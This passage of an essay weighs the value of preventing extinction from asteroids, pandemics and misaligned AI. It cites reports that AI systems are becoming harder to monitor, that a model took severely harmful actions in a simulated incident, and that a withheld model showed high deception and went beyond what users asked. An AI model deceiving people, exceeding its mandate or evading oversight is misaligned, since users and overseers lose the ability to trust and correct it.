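The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also found that AI systems are becoming harder to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let people catch an AI system doing something undesirable, and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) adds that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing the risks.

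Other signs were better. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide what they had done and no goals beyond the assigned task. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures.

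Most of this evidence can count either way. A company that reports its models' misbehaviour has built systems that misbehave, but it has also looked for the problem and admitted it. Withholding a model shows some restraint, although OpenAI confirmed the decision only after a newspaper had reported it. A company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone.

Even taken at face value, the good signs change the estimates only modestly. Suppose a company is 1.5 times as likely to withhold an unsafe model in a world of careful developers as in a world of reckless ones. In the example above, learning that a company had withheld such a model would raise the chance that developers are careful from 50% to 60%, *F* from 60 to 68, and *s* from 34 to about 40. Equally strong evidence of recklessness would cancel these changes.

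The example also assumes that careful developers lead to a much better future, and this is its weakest assumption. Holding back a deceptive product is evidence of competence and prudence, but very weak evidence about how people will treat animals or digital minds, or who will hold power in a thousand years. Decisions made at a handful of companies over a few months would matter greatly for the long run if the systems they build soon lock in their makers' values. If later generations can start again, today's conduct is mainly evidence about the risk over the next few years.

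### A critique that reverses the ranking

In 2022 five people with little background in the subject wrote a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's case for preventing extinction. They wrote it for a red-teaming challenge, in which participants try to find fault with a claim, and they had committed to that side before doing most of the research. They argued that the value of preventing human extinction depends on how the extinction would happen.

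Their discussion of insects shows how much the type of catastrophe can matter. Using a deliberately cautious assumption, they estimated that human activity has reduced the number of living insects by about 10¹⁷, or 14 million for each person. If insects' lives are mostly bad, a pandemic that killed only humans would bring back a great deal of suffering as insect numbers recovered, while an asteroid that killed everything would not. They warned that these estimates were highly uncertain, and it is just as uncertain whether insects have bad lives or can feel anything at all.

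One of the five gave only a 30% chance that it would be good to press a button that lowered the risk of extinction and changed nothing else, but a 75% chance that real efforts to reduce the risk were good overall. The difference came mainly from AI alignment, which might also prevent astronomical suffering, and to a lesser extent from work on pandemics, which might prevent a damaging collapse of civilisation. Protection against large asteroids is much more like pressing the button.

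This reverses the ranking in Trammell's example. Asteroid deflection saves average worlds and has few complications, which makes it the safest choice for someone who expects a good future but the hardest kind of prevention to justify for someone who expects a bad one. The author concluded that work to prevent a supervolcanic eruption might be a poor use of resources, "if not actively harmful".

The author multiplied 70% by 75% to get a 52.5% chance that preventing asteroid impacts is bad while preventing a takeover by misaligned AI is good. This assumes the two judgements are independent, as the author admitted, and they almost certainly are not. If lowering extinction risk is good in itself, work that does so and also has helpful side effects should be good too. The 30% chance that preventing impacts is good then falls entirely within the 75% chance that preventing takeover is good, leaving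 a 75 − 30 = 45% chance that only preventing takeover is good. On these figures, there is a 55% chance that the two kinds of work do not differ in this way.

Another of the five gave a 95% chance that preventing extinction from AI is good, and a 75% chance for extinction from other causes. This author expected the best and worst futures to matter most, and thought that an AI was much more likely to deliberately pursue good outcomes than bad ones. But the author worried that humans might be more likely than the average intelligent species to build a misaligned AI. In that case, leaving space to another species might be better, though nobody knows how often other species would make the same mistake.

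The other three gave overall probabilities of 50%, 55% and 85%. These numbers are opinions, and five people are too few to show much. But both people who separated the causes thought preventing an AI catastrophe was more likely to be good than preventing an asteroid impact. The first author's conclusion depends on a bad value for *c*, and the author acknowledged that it could change if someone found a way to build AI that might kill everyone but would never cause suffering.

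### The three causes side by side

In the table below, "argued" marks a claim that someone can defend without inventing numbers. "Guessed" marks a judgement that nobody can yet check.

| Cause | Saved world (*s*) | After the catastrophe (*c*) | Side effects (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and other natural events | **Argued:** close to *F*, because the danger does not depend on how people behave. **Guessed:** how much a failed response would reveal. | **Argued:** close to zero if nothing on Earth survives and there are no aliens. **Guessed:** whether both conditions would hold. | **Argued:** small for asteroid work, which changes little else. **Guessed:** whether anyone would misuse the means of deflection. |
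| Engineered pandemics | **Argued:** well below *F* for state weapons, and closer to it for laboratory accidents. **Guessed:** the size of the gap, and whether *s* is ever negative. | **Argued:** not simply zero, because other animals would remain and might found a civilisation. **Guessed:** how likely that is, and whether it would be better or worse than ours. | **Argued:** good if the work also prevents lesser outbreaks, and bad if it needs permanent surveillance. **Guessed:** how large these effects are. |
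| Misaligned AI | **Argued:** lower if recklessness causes the danger, and further from zero if powerful technology does. **Guessed:** which effect is larger. | **Argued:** probably not an empty universe, because the AI could settle space itself. **Guessed:** how good or bad its future would be. | **Argued:** potentially large, because alignment also changes futures without a takeover. **Guessed:** whether the overall effect is good. |
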